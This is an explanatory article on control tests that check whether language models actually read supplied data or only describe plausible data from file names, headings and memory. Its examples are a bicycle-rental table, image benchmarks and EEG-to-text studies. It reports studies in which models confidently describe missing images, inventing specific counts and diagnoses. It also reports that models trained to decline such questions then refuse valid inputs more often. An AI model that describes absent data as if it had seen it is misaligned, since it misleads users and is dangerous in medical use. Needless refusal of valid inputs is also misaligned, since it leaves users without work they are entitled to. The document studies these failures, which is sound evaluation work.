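# Testing whether a model reads a dataset or only describes a plausible one

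## What is the difference between reading a dataset and describing a plausible one?

A user can give a spreadsheet to a large language model, the kind of program behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, and ask what is in it. The model's description of the columns, trends and odd values is often correct, but this does not show that the model read the data, because a model can describe many tables correctly without using any of the numbers in them. Researchers check whether a model used the data with control conditions, which are versions of a test in which one source of information is missing or altered while everything else stays the same.

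Suppose a file called bike_rentals_by_hour.csv holds these six rows (the numbers are invented).

| hour | temperature (°C) | rentals |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 11 | 38 |
| 8 | 13 | 231 |
| 11 | 18 | 140 |
| 14 | 22 | 176 |
| 17 | 21 | 204 |
| 22 | 14 | 47 |

Suppose also that a model returns this description: "Rentals are lowest early in the morning and late in the evening, peak around the commuting hours, and tend to be higher when it is warmer." The data support every claim. Counts are lowest at hours 6 and 22 and highest at hours 8 and 17, and the three warmest hours average 173 rentals, compared with 105 for the three coolest. But anyone who has lived in a city could have written this description from the headings alone.

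A duller description would be "The morning peak is higher than the evening peak, 231 against 204, although the morning hour is eight degrees cooler." Nobody could get 231 and 204 from the headings. It is easier to guess which peak is higher. Someone guessing without any information would be right about half the time, and this expected score is called the chance level.

The schema of a table is its column names, data types and layout. The context is everything the model receives besides the values, including the prompt, file name, column names and labels. The prior is what the model would expect the data to show from its context and training alone. The commuting-hours sentence is more or less a prior written out. Reading the data means producing an output that depends on the values in the file in the correct way, and not only on context or memory.

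Describing data from names alone can also be a legitimate task. *TACO* (2026) presents a system that writes descriptions of database columns using only table and column names, because privacy rules often prohibit access to the values. Such descriptions are useful for searching a database, but they become a problem when a user mistakes one for a finding from the data.

### Two senses of "recognise"

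When people say that a model recognises a dataset, they can mean two different things. The model may identify a known file from memory. For example, given the first rows of the Titanic passenger list, it names the list and perhaps continues it. Or it may work out the structure of a file it has not seen before, for instance that one column rises with another, or that a column of codes splits the rows into two groups.

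Remembering a dataset and reading one need separate tests. A model could recite a famous table of iris measurements and still miss the morning peak in the bicycle table, while a model with no memory of any public dataset could get the bicycle table entirely right. Confusing the two abilities mostly makes models look better at analysis than they are, because a remembered summary of the Titanic data will agree with the Titanic file.

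Memorisation is the ability to reproduce parts of a dataset verbatim because it was in the training data. Contamination is prior exposure to test data that makes a score a poor measure of performance on new data. *When Large Language Models Know the Table* (Silvestri, Veglianti and colleagues, 2025) stresses the distinction because a model can benefit from having seen a dataset without reproducing any row verbatim. A model that fails to recite a file may therefore still have seen it. A safer test uses a held-out schema, which is a table layout with column names that the model did not see in training.

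### Five places a description can come from

A description can draw on any of these, usually several at once:

1. The prompt and the file name. "bike_rentals_by_hour.csv" gives away the subject and the unit of time before anyone opens the file.
2. The column names, which supply the commuting peaks and the warm-weather effect.
3. The marginal distributions, meaning how the values of one column are spread, ignoring the other columns. Rentals run from 38 to 231 with a mean of about 139, whichever hour each count belongs to.
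4. The joint structure, meaning how values in different columns of the same row go together. The count of 231 sits in the row for hour 8, at 13 degrees.
5. Memory of the exact file. A freshly invented table leaves this source empty; a famous public one may not.

Each control takes away or spoils some of these and leaves the rest.

| Control | What happens to the bicycle table | Source removed | What a description can still use |
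|---|---|---|---|
| Missing input | The prompt and headings arrive without the six rows | Marginal distributions, joint structure | Prompt, file name, column names, memory |
| Noise | Random numbers fill all three columns | The real marginal distributions and joint structure | Prompt, file name, column names, memory |
| Identical groups | A coin toss labels each row "member" or "visitor" | Any real link between the label and the counts | Everything else, including what "member" suggests |
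| Contradicted expectation | Hours 6 and 8 trade counts, and so do hours 17 and 22 | None, but the prior now points to the wrong answer | All five, with the values against the names |
| Memory test | Three rows arrive and the model must supply the next | The values of the hidden rows | Context, the visible rows, memory |
| Neutral prompt and file name | The file becomes table1.csv | Prompt and file name | Column names, values, memory |
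| Renamed columns | The headings become f1, f2, f3 | Column names | Prompt, file name, values, memory |
| Scrambled columns | The values of each column change rows independently | Joint structure | Names, marginal distributions, memory |
| Mirrored values | Each number flips within its column's range, so 38 becomes 231 | Memory of the exact rows | Names, and the joint structure in mirrored form |
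| Held-out schema | A new table with unfamiliar columns takes its place | Memory, and expectations tied to familiar names | The new table's values and its prompt |

How much renaming columns weakens the second source depends on the table, and it doesn't always remove that source entirely, because a column's meaning can often be inferred from its values. Whole numbers between 6 and 22 beside what look like temperatures in degrees Celsius still suggest hours of the day, whatever the column is called. *Metadata Reconstruction from Values Alone* (2026) tests whether a column's meaning can be recovered without its name, and reports that for columns such as first names, T-shirt sizes and cities, the values are nearly enough on their own.

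Several of the controls are also informative only when compared with another result. For example, the drop in description quality from the original table to the scrambled one isolates the effect of the joint structure, because the two tables have the same names and marginal distributions and differ only in that structure. A good description of the scrambled table does not isolate anything on its own.

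### The condition in symbols

Let Y be the model's output, D the data and C the context. A description that ignores the data satisfies

p(Y | D, C) = p(Y | C)

The equation means that once the context is fixed, knowing the values does not change the probability of any particular output. Testing this means holding C fixed, changing D, and checking whether the outputs change. One run on each file is not enough, because chat models choose their words partly at random and two runs on the same file will differ anyway. The test has to compare the distribution of outputs over many runs on one file with the distribution on another.

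Conditioning on C matters because, across the files people upload, a model's descriptions correlate with the data even if the model never opens the files. Files named after bicycle rentals, for example, mostly do have commuting peaks. The model's failure to read the data shows only when the numbers change but the name stays the same.

Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, put a number on what a model gains from seeing its input. They train one copy of a model on the inputs X and another on a null input, for most language tasks an empty string, and compare how well the two predict the right answer, which in their notation is Y:

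I(X → Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

Here H(Y) is the model's average surprise, in bits, at the right answer when it gets no input, and H(Y | X) is its average surprise when it gets the input. The full notation has a subscript for the family of models, since one family may be able to use information that another cannot. If the input and answer are independent, the gain is zero.

For a single question, the gain is the base-2 logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the right answer with the input, minus the same logarithm without the input. For example, a model might put 50% on a true statement about the bicycle table, "the morning peak is higher", from the headings alone and 95% once it has the rows, a gain of 0.93 bits. For another true statement, "rentals peak at commuting hours", it might go from 90% to 95%, a gain of 0.08 bits. The model ends up equally sure of both, but only the gain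 on the morning peak is much evidence that it read the rows.

A tester has to adapt the calculation for a chat assistant, because Ethayarajh and colleagues train two models and a tester normally has one. For tables, a null input is any input with nothing to find, which includes no file, random noise, and groups that do not differ, as well as an empty string.

A related approach measures how much a model's answers change, regardless of whether they are correct. In *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024) define one score for how much a supplied passage affects a model's answer and another for how easily the model's answers about a given person or place can be changed. (Their "context" is the supplied passage, so for a table it corresponds to D, not to C.) They hypothesise that models rely more on prior knowledge for things that appeared often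 in their training data. If this is also true of datasets, famous datasets are the worst ones to use for testing.

If a model is reading D, its answers must depend on D, but that dependence is not sufficient to show reading. A model that always reported the count in the last row as the maximum would give answers that change from file to file and are nearly always wrong. For the bicycle table, it would answer 47.

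A model may also answer from memory. A few distinctive rows may lead it to identify a public dataset and repeat a published summary of it. The output then depends on D, since other rows would not have triggered the recall, and it may be correct, but the model has used the values only to identify the file. To detect this, a tester can alter the data so that the right answer changes but the file stays recognisable, then check whether the model gives the new answer or the published one.

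### Changes that should matter and changes that should not

Whether an output changed correctly depends on what the tester did to the table. Reordering the rows of the bicycle table should leave the answer alone, because each count keeps its hour and the busiest hour is still 8. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables*, write the rule as

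Answer(Q, π(T)) = Answer(Q, T)

where T is the table, Q the question and π any reordering of the data rows beneath a fixed header. Questions about position, such as what the last row holds, are exempt. So, in effect, are tables in which the order is itself data: delete the hour column and the sequence of rows becomes the only record of time.

In *The Power of Order*, Dong, Chen and colleagues (2026) apply the same rule to columns. They count 6! × 3! = 4,320 layouts of the bicycle table that all carry the same information, and about 1.6 billion for a table with eight data rows and eight columns. A language model receives each layout as one long string of text, in which order normally carries meaning, and both teams found that order alone can change what models return. When it does, the output depends on how the data is arranged, which it shouldn't.

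Scrambling the values within columns should change the model's answer. If we reorder the rentals column to 204, 47, 231, 38, 140 and 176 and leave hour and temperature in place, the busiest hour becomes 11, the warmest hour has the fewest rentals, and 8 o'clock has very few. Nothing in the plausible description from the start is still true. The column's range and mean don't change, so a correct description of the scrambled table should keep those and leave out the commuters. If the model still mentions commuters, it got them from the context or from memory.

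Replacing the rows gives results that are easier to interpret than deleting them. Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) point out in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* that half an input is unlike anything in a model's training, so the model may be reacting to the unusual input rather than showing how it treats whole ones. They instead replace part of the input with the corresponding part of another example and count how often the prediction changes. For the bicycle table, that would mean putting six rows from a different town under the same headings and file name.

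Those six rows can also serve as a decoy, a plausible but wrong file shown alongside the right one. A judge reads the description and tries to pick the file it was written about. With three decoys, a judge guessing at random would be right one time in four.

### Where the controls come from

Withholding part of the input became common practice in two fields that have little to do with spreadsheets. One was visual question answering, in which a program receives a photograph and a question about it. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) reported that in a widely used dataset "tennis" was the right answer to 41% of the questions beginning "What sport is", and that answering "yes" to every question beginning "Do you see a" scored 87% without using the picture. People had written the questions while looking at the pictures, and they rarely asked about an object, such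 as a clock tower, unless it was there. So for each question the team had workers look for a second, similar picture with a different answer, so that a program that ignores the picture must get one of the two wrong. This required answers that vary for a given question, P(A | Q), much as a test on tables needs data that vary within one context. Balancing the answers overall, P(A), would not have been enough. A question-only program trained on the old data scored 48.2% on the old questions and 41.4% on the balanced ones. The best program that used the pictures lost nearly as much, falling from 60.4% to 54.2%. *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* (2017) then rearranged the data so that the common answers differed between training and test, and *Overcoming Language Priors in Visual Question Answering with Adversarial Regularization* (2018) described the question-only model as a standard baseline.

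The other field was natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or leaves it open. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. It got 67% right on the dataset SNLI, where always choosing the most common label gets 34%, and about 53% on the more varied MultiNLI. The clues came from the habits of the paid workers who wrote the hypotheses. For example, a worker asked to contradict a sentence about a woman selling bamboo sticks wrote that she is not taking money for them, and the word "not" signals a contradiction. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, tried the same thing on ten datasets and beat the most-common-label score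 on six. On one of the six, their hypothesis-only model scored 86.6%, while the best published result for models given both sentences was 80.6%. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found such clues in hypotheses written by language models too.

Much of the later debate concerns what a partial-input baseline proves. A low score does not show that a dataset is free of shortcuts. In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) split a coded label between premise and hypothesis, so that neither sentence alone helped predict the label but the two together revealed it. A high score does not show that models trained on the full data ignore the rest of the input, either. In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) took examples that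 a restricted model had got right and edited the surrounding text until the correct label changed. RoBERTa, a full-input model, gave the new label 75% to 90% of the time in seven of the eight kinds of edit, but only 42% of the time in the eighth, from "neutral" to "entailment", so the title somewhat overstates the result. Elazar and colleagues tested more tasks and models and found that reliance on half the input varies with the data. They also found that as GPT-3 received more worked examples, its accuracy rose but it became less responsive to swapped inputs. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), which studies language models that judge where an AI agent's run went wrong, still repeats the older caution that a successful baseline shows that a cue exists, not that models use it.

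A partial-input baseline trains a new model from scratch on the reduced input, so it measures how much the remaining part reveals about the answer. Someone testing how a commercial assistant handles data files cannot retrain it and has to give the reduced input to the same model that handles full files. The result is more directly relevant to the model people use, but it is also open to Elazar and colleagues' objection to deletion, which is that the model may answer strangely only because the file is missing.

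## What does a model say when the data are missing?

The simplest control is to leave the file out. A tester asks a model to describe bike_rentals_by_hour.csv without attaching anything and checks whether the model describes the file anyway.

1. Write the request exactly as a user would with the file attached, for example "Describe the main patterns in the attached file." To keep the column names in the context, type them into the request, because otherwise they vanish along with the file.
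2. Send the request many times with the file and many times without it, in a new conversation each time. Change nothing else, and do not mention that the file is missing.
3. Sort the no-file responses. Some will point out that there is no file, some may offer an openly hypothetical description, and some may describe the file as if it were there.
4. Count the responses that describe the file as if it were there, and report their share with the model's name and the date. Small samples leave a wide margin: 13 such descriptions in 20 runs is 65%, with a 95% interval from about 43% to 82%.

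Asking for the missing file is a good response, but it does not show that a model reads files. The model may detect every missing attachment and still, when given the six rows, write about commuters without using the counts.

### What models did without the images

The best evidence comes from questions about images. In *Mirage* (March 2026), Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues assembled 200 such questions and sent them to models with no image attached. The set, which they call Phantom-0, has ten questions in each of 20 categories, such as chest X-rays, licence plates and floor plans. A typical question asks what type of fracture is visible in "this chest X-ray". Where a question also made sense without an image, such as one about the phase of the moon, they added a sentence telling the model to answer from the image.

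They call a response a "mirage" if it describes the absent image without expressing any doubt. GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and their variants produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average when prompted with only the question. The responses were often very specific. Gemini-3-Pro counted ninety-eight people in a crowd photograph that did not exist. When asked to identify the tissue on a missing microscope slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle.

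Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini-3-Pro 200 times for a diagnosis from each of five kinds of medical image, again without attaching an image. The model named some disease far more often than it reported a normal finding, so it did not simply fall back on the most ordinary answer. If models respond to missing data files in the same way, they may report a striking trend where the real file has none.

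The models produced more mirages when the team gave them a common evaluation instruction, to base their statements on the visual evidence. With that instruction, most models produced mirages 90% to 100% of the time. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, found a similar effect in a smaller model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. An instruction to answer directly raised its mirage rate on blank and mismatched images from 45% to 90%. So a tester who adds "use only the data in the file" to a prompt should not assume that the model will check for a file.

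Newer models have not obviously stopped doing this. *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, on images that were right, unrelated or blank. It reports mirage rates of 57.3% to 75.0% across all inputs, but a quarter of those inputs had the right image. For the blank and unrelated images alone, the rates come to between 76% and 100%.

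All of these rates depend on how a judge classifies free text. For Phantom-0, Asadi and colleagues asked GPT-5 whether each response mentioned a missing image or showed uncertainty. If GPT-5 found neither, the response counted as a mirage, even if it did not describe an image, such as one that only made general remarks about fractures. Ahmed and colleagues used the same judging template with gpt-4o-mini and compared its labels with human labels on 420 responses. It caught 96% of the responses that people called mirages, but people agreed with only 48% of the ones it called mirages. The 48% does not transfer to Phantom-0, because many of those responses concerned a wrong image, not a missing one, and this judge counts even an accurate description of the wrong image as a mirage. It is still a good reason to check some of the judge's decisions by hand.

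None of these studies tested spreadsheets. The procedure and the scoring arithmetic below also apply to data files, but the rates do not, and Asadi and colleagues limit their conclusions to systems that take images and other media. The rates for data files could be higher or lower. Users often paste a small table into the prompt as text, and a model may notice missing text more easily than a missing image. Some assistants open files by running code, which normally returns an error message if the file is missing. However, a request that names the file and lists its columns gives a model plenty of material for inventing a description.

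The models acknowledged missing images more often in the companies' chat apps than through the programming interfaces that developers use. But adding "Number of attachments: 1" to the question raised the chat apps' mirage rates to levels similar to those of the programming interfaces. An assistant's own software might insert a line like that when an upload fails halfway, so a tester should run the control in the product that people will use.

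### How much of a score survives without the data

How often a model describes missing data is a separate measurement from how often it answers correctly without them, which depends heavily on the questions. Asadi and colleagues tested four models on six published sets of image and video questions, with and without the visual input. Their mirage score is the accuracy without the visual input, a0, divided by the accuracy with it, a1. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy without the visual input. The averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical ones at the upper end.

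The trouble with this ratio is that it ignores chance. One of the six benchmarks, VQA-RAD, consists of 430 yes/no questions about radiology images. A model that scored 70% with the images and tossed a coin without them would have a mirage score of 50/70, or 71%, although it had kept nothing that it learned from the question text. A fairer measure subtracts the chance level, c, from both accuracies:

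(a0 − c) / (a1 − c)

Without the images, GPT-5.1 correctly answered 456 of the 1,042 questions in MicroVQA, a microscopy benchmark. That is 43.8%, compared with 61.5% with the images, a ratio of 71%. The questions have five options, so chance accuracy (c) is 20%. Subtracting c from both scores gives zero to a model that guesses at random when the images are missing, and it lowers GPT-5.1's ratio to 23.8/41.5, or 57%.

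Asadi and colleagues give enough counts to repeat the calculation for three models on three benchmarks. They say MicroVQA and the medical benchmark MedXpertQA-MM have five options per question, and MMMU-Pro, which covers 30 academic subjects, has four.

| Benchmark | Model | Without images | With images | Plain ratio | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 43.8% | 61.5% | 71% | 57% |
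| MicroVQA | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 44.9% | 63.5% | 71% | 57% |
| MicroVQA | Gemini-3-Pro | 32.1% | 68.8% | 47% | 25% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 67% | 52% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 49.2% | 65.9% | 75% | 64% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini-3-Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 49% | 31% |
| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 47.9% | 76.0% | 63% | 45% |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 49.6% | 68.0% | 73% | 57% |
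| MMMU-Pro | Gemini-3-Pro | 44.6% | 81.0% | 55% | 35% |

Much of the paper's finding holds after the correction. Every model did clearly better than chance without the images, and on these benchmarks GPT-5.1 and Gemini-2.5-Pro kept roughly half or more of their above-chance accuracy. Gemini-3-Pro kept about a third or less. But the paper's strongest claim does not hold, which is that accuracy without images exceeded the extra accuracy gained from them in every pairing of model and benchmark. This is the same as claiming that accuracy without images was always more than 50% of accuracy with them. On a yes/no test, a model that guessed at random without the images would meet that standard unless its accuracy with them were perfect. The ratio is also below 50% in two of the nine rows, both for Gemini-3-Pro, though those counts may come from different runs than the ones behind the claim.

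The chance level, c, has to match the number of options and the scoring rule. When the number of options varies, c is the average across questions of one over the number of options. Some scoring rules make c much lower. *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (Kołos, Statkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) presents PoVisLE, a benchmark of questions about Polish culture and language. It counts a multiple-choice answer as correct only if the model picks the right option under every rotation of the option order. With four options, independent guesses would succeed on one question in 256 on average, instead of one in four.

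Refusals also complicate the measure, because a model that refuses to answer without the file scores below chance, which makes the corrected ratio negative. This rarely happened in the multiple-choice runs because the prompts required the model to select exactly one answer. That requirement also makes a blind answer weaker evidence of misbehaviour than a mirage on Phantom-0, where the model could respond that it saw no image.

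### A text-only model that beat radiologists

To see how much the wording of questions can reveal, Asadi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small text-only language model, on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark, with the X-rays removed. On held-out questions, it outscored every leading image-capable model they compared it with and beat the radiologists' average by more than 10%. Its written explanations were sometimes indistinguishable from the reference explanations.

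Qwen released the base model about nine months before ReXVQA appeared, so the model probably had not seen the benchmark in its original training. It learned from the training questions which answers tend to follow certain wording. Like other partial-input baselines, it shows that the questions contain strong clues, but it doesn't show that the leading models used them. The comparison with the radiologists was also uneven because, unlike the model, they had not studied 100,000 sample questions beforehand.

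### Telling the model that the image is missing

Asadi and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 questions about missing images in two ways. In one, they didn't mention that the image was missing. In the other, they told the model that the image had been removed and asked for its best guess and its reason. Accuracy was lower on all three benchmarks they tried when the model was told. Across the 30 subjects of MMMU-Pro, telling the model lowered accuracy in 23, raised it in five and made no difference in two.

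They propose that when the model is told the image is missing, it reasons cautiously from the question and picks the most likely option. When it isn't told, they think it constructs an image that would fit one of the options, using patterns in the benchmark's wording that it doesn't use in the first case. They acknowledge that they inferred this from the scores and did not examine the model's internal workings.

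The model was also asked to give a written reason, and the added text contradicted an earlier instruction to answer from the image. Either could lower accuracy without any change in how the model uses hidden clues. A third version of the prompt, which states that the image is missing but keeps the original answer format, would help separate these explanations.

Whichever explanation is right, the two versions measure different things. In the earlier notation, leaving out the file changes D, while announcing its absence also changes C. The guessing version may therefore understate how many questions a model can answer without the data, which matters for benchmarks that were screened with it. MicroVQA used models' guesses without images to find and remove language shortcuts, but GPT-5.1 still answered 43.8% of the remaining questions correctly without images when it wasn't told to guess.

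Telling the model that a data file is missing does have a use. A tester can ask, "There is no file; what would you expect bike_rentals_by_hour.csv to show?" to get the model to write out its prior, then compare the answer with the description of the real file. This prompt should not replace the one that doesn't mention that the file is missing.

### Removing the questions that models answer blind

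One remedy is to delete the questions that models can answer without images. Asadi and colleagues propose B-Clean, which runs several models on a benchmark without images, removes every question that at least one of them gets right, and scores the same models with images on the remaining questions. An optional step fits a text-only model to the benchmark and removes the questions it can answer. Without that step, B-Clean removed 77.0% of the questions in MicroVQA, 74.3% in MedXpertQA-MM and 75.3% in MMMU-Pro when run with GPT-5.1, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Gemini-3-Pro.

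Much of this removal would have happened even if the questions contained no clues to their answers. If three models guess independently at random among five options, the probability that all three miss a given question is 0.8³, or 0.512, so the procedure would remove about 49% of the questions. With the four options of MMMU-Pro, it would remove 58%. With the real models, it removed more than that, so luck doesn't explain all of the removals, but the share removed is a poor guide to how many questions were faulty. That share also grows with every model added. Ten random guessers would remove 89% of a five-option test even if none of its questions were faulty.

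The models' actual successes look scattered, too. On MicroVQA the best blind score was 44.9%, so the procedure would have removed about 45% of the questions if the three models had all answered the same ones correctly. If their successes had been independent, at the rates they achieved, it would have removed 79%. It removed 77.0%, which is close to the figure for independence. There was no large set of easy questions that every model could answer blind, and many questions were removed because of a single correct answer from one model.

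With the images, GPT-5.1 got 15.4% on the cleaned MicroVQA, below the 20% expected from guessing among five options. But the cleaned set contains only questions that GPT-5.1 had answered wrongly without the image, so whenever it gives the same answer with the image, it is wrong again. A model that always repeated its earlier answers would score zero on this set, while one that always picked at random from the other four options would score 25%. So 20% is no longer the chance level, and the low score is not evidence that the images misled GPT-5.1. The shortfall is also small. GPT-5.1 got about 37 of the 240 questions right, compared with the 48 expected from ordinary guessing, and luck alone would produce a shortfall this large about one time in 20.

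The procedure also deletes questions that work. *Auditing Failure Attribution* points out that the difference between a full-input score and a partial-input score equals gains minus losses. For GPT-5.1 on MicroVQA, 61.5% of 1,042 questions is about 641, and it got 456 right without images, so the images must have turned at least 185 wrong answers into right ones. Only about 37 of those questions can still be in the cleaned set, because that is all GPT-5.1 got right there. The other 148 or so went because one of the Gemini models had answered them correctly blind. (This assumes that GPT-5.1's scores before and after cleaning come from the same answers.)

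Asadi and colleagues warn against treating the cleaned scores as absolute or comparing them with the scores of models not used in the cleaning. But they take the changed rankings on two of the benchmarks as a sign that the original rankings were partly inflated. Both changes are small, and sampling error could explain either. On MedXpertQA-MM, two models 0.4 percentage points apart swapped places and ended 2.0 points apart. On MMMU-Pro, the models that swapped ended 1.1 points apart on 428 questions.

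Repeating the blind test can reduce the role of luck in filtering questions about data files. The filter could remove a question only when the same model answers it correctly three times out of three, with the options reshuffled each time. Three random guessers would then remove about 2% of a five-option test, compared with 49% when each guesses once.

### Detecting mirages and training models to decline

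A missing-input test cannot show what a model does when the input is there. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of mirages inside two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-32B-VL-Instruct, when the image was present. They asked each question with and without the image. They labelled the response with the image as mirage-like if both responses gave the same answer in much the same words, and as not mirage-like if the model, when asked without the image, said it could not answer. They then trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict the label from the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing its input.

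To stop the probes from simply learning topics, the team paired reworded versions of one question about one image that had received different labels. On these pairs, probes on the models' main internal pathway reached up to 75% accuracy for Ovis and 72% for Qwen, where guessing gives 50%. Probes that used the difference between the activations with and without the image reached 97% and 96% on VQA-RAD. Part of that success may be circular, because the labels came from comparing the same two conditions. A model can also give the same correct answer with and without the image because the question made it easy and the image confirmed it, and that answer would be labelled a mirage. Ben-Levi and colleagues acknowledge that the labels are approximate and the results only correlational.

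They also suggest that there are two kinds of mirage. In one, the model builds something like a false image internally and answers from that. In the other, it answers from the text without addressing what the image shows. With a spreadsheet, the first kind of model would invent rows and summarise them, while the second would report commuting peaks because it already expects them, without inventing any rows. The team presents this distinction as a hypothesis, and the evidence for it is indirect. The probes worked best on VQA-RAD, where the question text did not help Ovis find the right answer.

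Miah and colleagues use a separate image encoder, rather than the model's internals, to measure how well parts of the image match the question at successive stages of processing. They withhold the answer when the match does not build up in the later stages. This alone cut the mirage rate to 7.5% of all inputs, or 10% of the blank and unrelated ones, and correctly sorted 83.5% of inputs into related, unrelated and blank. The sorting accuracy matters because a filter that withheld every answer would also have a low mirage rate, namely zero.

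Ahmed and colleagues try to change the model itself. Their starting point is that ordinary training hardly penalises a model for ignoring images. If A is the answer, V the image and Q the question, the best model that ignores the image has an average training loss higher than the best model that uses it by

H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V)

This is the information the image adds once the question is known. It is much like the gain that Ethayarajh and colleagues measured, but with the question held fixed. When the question almost determines the answer, the difference is close to zero. Training data also rarely pair a question with a missing image, so the model doesn't learn what to do in that case. The mathematics would be the same for a table, but the paper does not address how often training data include requests whose table is missing.

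To fix this, they first train the model to match questions with their images. They then train it on each question four times: with the right image, a blank one, a wrong image of the same kind, and a wrong image of a different kind. The correct response to the last three is to decline. Across 15 training runs covering ten models, mirage rates on blank and wrong images fell from 45–88% to 3–18%. But the models also declined more often when the image was right. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's refusals on valid images rose from 2.6% to an average of 14.8%, and another model refused 44% of them in one run.

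After training on only valid and blank images, Qwen2.5-VL-7B never described a blank image, but it produced mirages on about 92% of mismatched images. An assistant might likewise ask for a missing spreadsheet every time and still describe bicycle rentals when the attachment holds hospital admissions, so a tester has to try both a missing file and a wrong one.

### When the blind score is low

A test can have a low blind score and still be unsound. Kołos and colleagues rewrote or removed PoVisLE questions that models could answer without the image, and also ran models with the image and the answer options but no question. They cite the poor results of such tests as confirmation that text alone, or the options alone, cannot solve the benchmark. This is a reasonable conclusion about those partial inputs, but it leaves open whether a model can get the answer by combining the text with a small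 part of the image, without understanding the rest.

Feng and colleagues' artificial example with a split label showed that this is possible in principle. They also found it in SNLI, the dataset of sentence pairs described earlier. A model that saw only the hypothesis got 70.1% right. When it was also given the last noun of the premise, its accuracy rose to 74.6%. With that one extra word, it solved 15% of the examples that the hypothesis-only model had failed, which researchers had been treating as the hard ones.

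One hypothesis was "The young boy is crying", and the extra word was "camera". In the training data, children near a camera are usually smiling at it, so the word pointed to a contradiction, even though no person could tell from it whether a boy is crying. A hypothesis-only baseline would never find this shortcut because its input doesn't include the extra word.

Feng and colleagues compare each partial-input baseline to a test of one guess about what shortcut a model might use. Nobody can list all the possible guesses, and the multiple-choice dataset SWAG shows why that matters. Its makers chose the wrong answers to defeat a collection of partial-input and other simple classifiers, but BERT, a stronger model that saw the full input, then solved the dataset easily.

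The same can happen with a data file. Suppose a model given the headings but not the file does no better than chance on questions about hourly bicycle rentals. With the file attached, it might still answer from only the headings and the first two rows. Those rows contain the table's lowest and highest counts, 38 and 231, so the model could correctly name the quietest and busiest hours without reading the evening rows.

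## Does the model do better on real data than on noise?

A model that reports missing files may still describe a file without using its contents. To check for this, a tester can fill the bicycle table with random numbers and score the model's description against the facts of the real table. If descriptions of the random rows score as well as descriptions of the real ones, the model's scores do not depend on reading the real data.

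This control has exposed serious problems in research on turning brain recordings into text, where a language model can also write something plausible without using the signal.

### Translating brain activity into sentences

Electroencephalography (EEG) measures the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Headsets have 12 to 256 electrodes and typically pick up signals of 2 to 500 millionths of a volt, according to *A Survey on Bridging EEG Signals and Generative AI* (Shukla, Torres and colleagues, 2025). EEG registers changes within milliseconds but gives only a rough idea of where in the brain they occur.

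Many studies use ZuCo, a pair of datasets recorded from people reading film reviews and Wikipedia sentences while wearing EEG electrodes. An eye tracker followed their gaze, so researchers can cut each recording into one piece per word. The task is to reconstruct the sentence from this sequence of pieces. Usually, a network converts the EEG into input for a language model, which then writes the sentence.

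A language model writes one word at a time, and each word depends on the ones before it. During training, developers often feed it the correct previous words in place of its own guesses, which speeds up learning. This is called teacher forcing. Several EEG studies also used it during evaluation, which changes what the score measures. If E is the EEG, w a correct word and ŵ a word the model wrote itself, the two ways of predicting word i are:

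- without teacher forcing: p(wᵢ | E, ŵ₁, …, ŵᵢ₋₁)
- with teacher forcing: p(wᵢ | E, w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁)

Teacher forcing gives the model the correct previous words, which often contain most of the answer. *Escaping the BLEU Trap* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that receives "The US president" and predicts "Washington". It doesn't need a brain recording to do that. A paralysed person using a brain-to-text device could not supply the correct previous words, because the device is meant to find them.

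### Every combination of EEG and noise

Jo, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?*, trained the same model design on either EEG or random numbers from a normal distribution, then tested each trained model on both. They did this with three language models, BART, Pegasus and T5. The scores below are BLEU-1, roughly the percentage of words in the output that also occur in the correct sentence, with a penalty for output that is too short. "TF" means teacher forcing during evaluation.

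| Trained on | Tested on | BART | Pegasus | T5 | BART, TF | Pegasus, TF | T5, TF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EEG | EEG | 13.69 | 8.47 | 16.64 | 39.31 | 38.18 | 43.50 |
| EEG | Noise | 13.87 | 8.58 | 15.42 | 39.34 | 38.30 | 43.53 |
| Noise | EEG | 14.05 | 9.12 | 15.95 | 39.67 | 39.10 | 43.47 |
| Noise | Noise | 14.22 | 9.06 | 15.54 | 39.69 | 39.17 | 43.63 |

Teacher forcing multiplied the scores by between 2.6 and 4.5, which made models that were hardly using the EEG look much more capable than they were. The tie between EEG and noise also appears without teacher forcing, so teacher forcing did not cause it.

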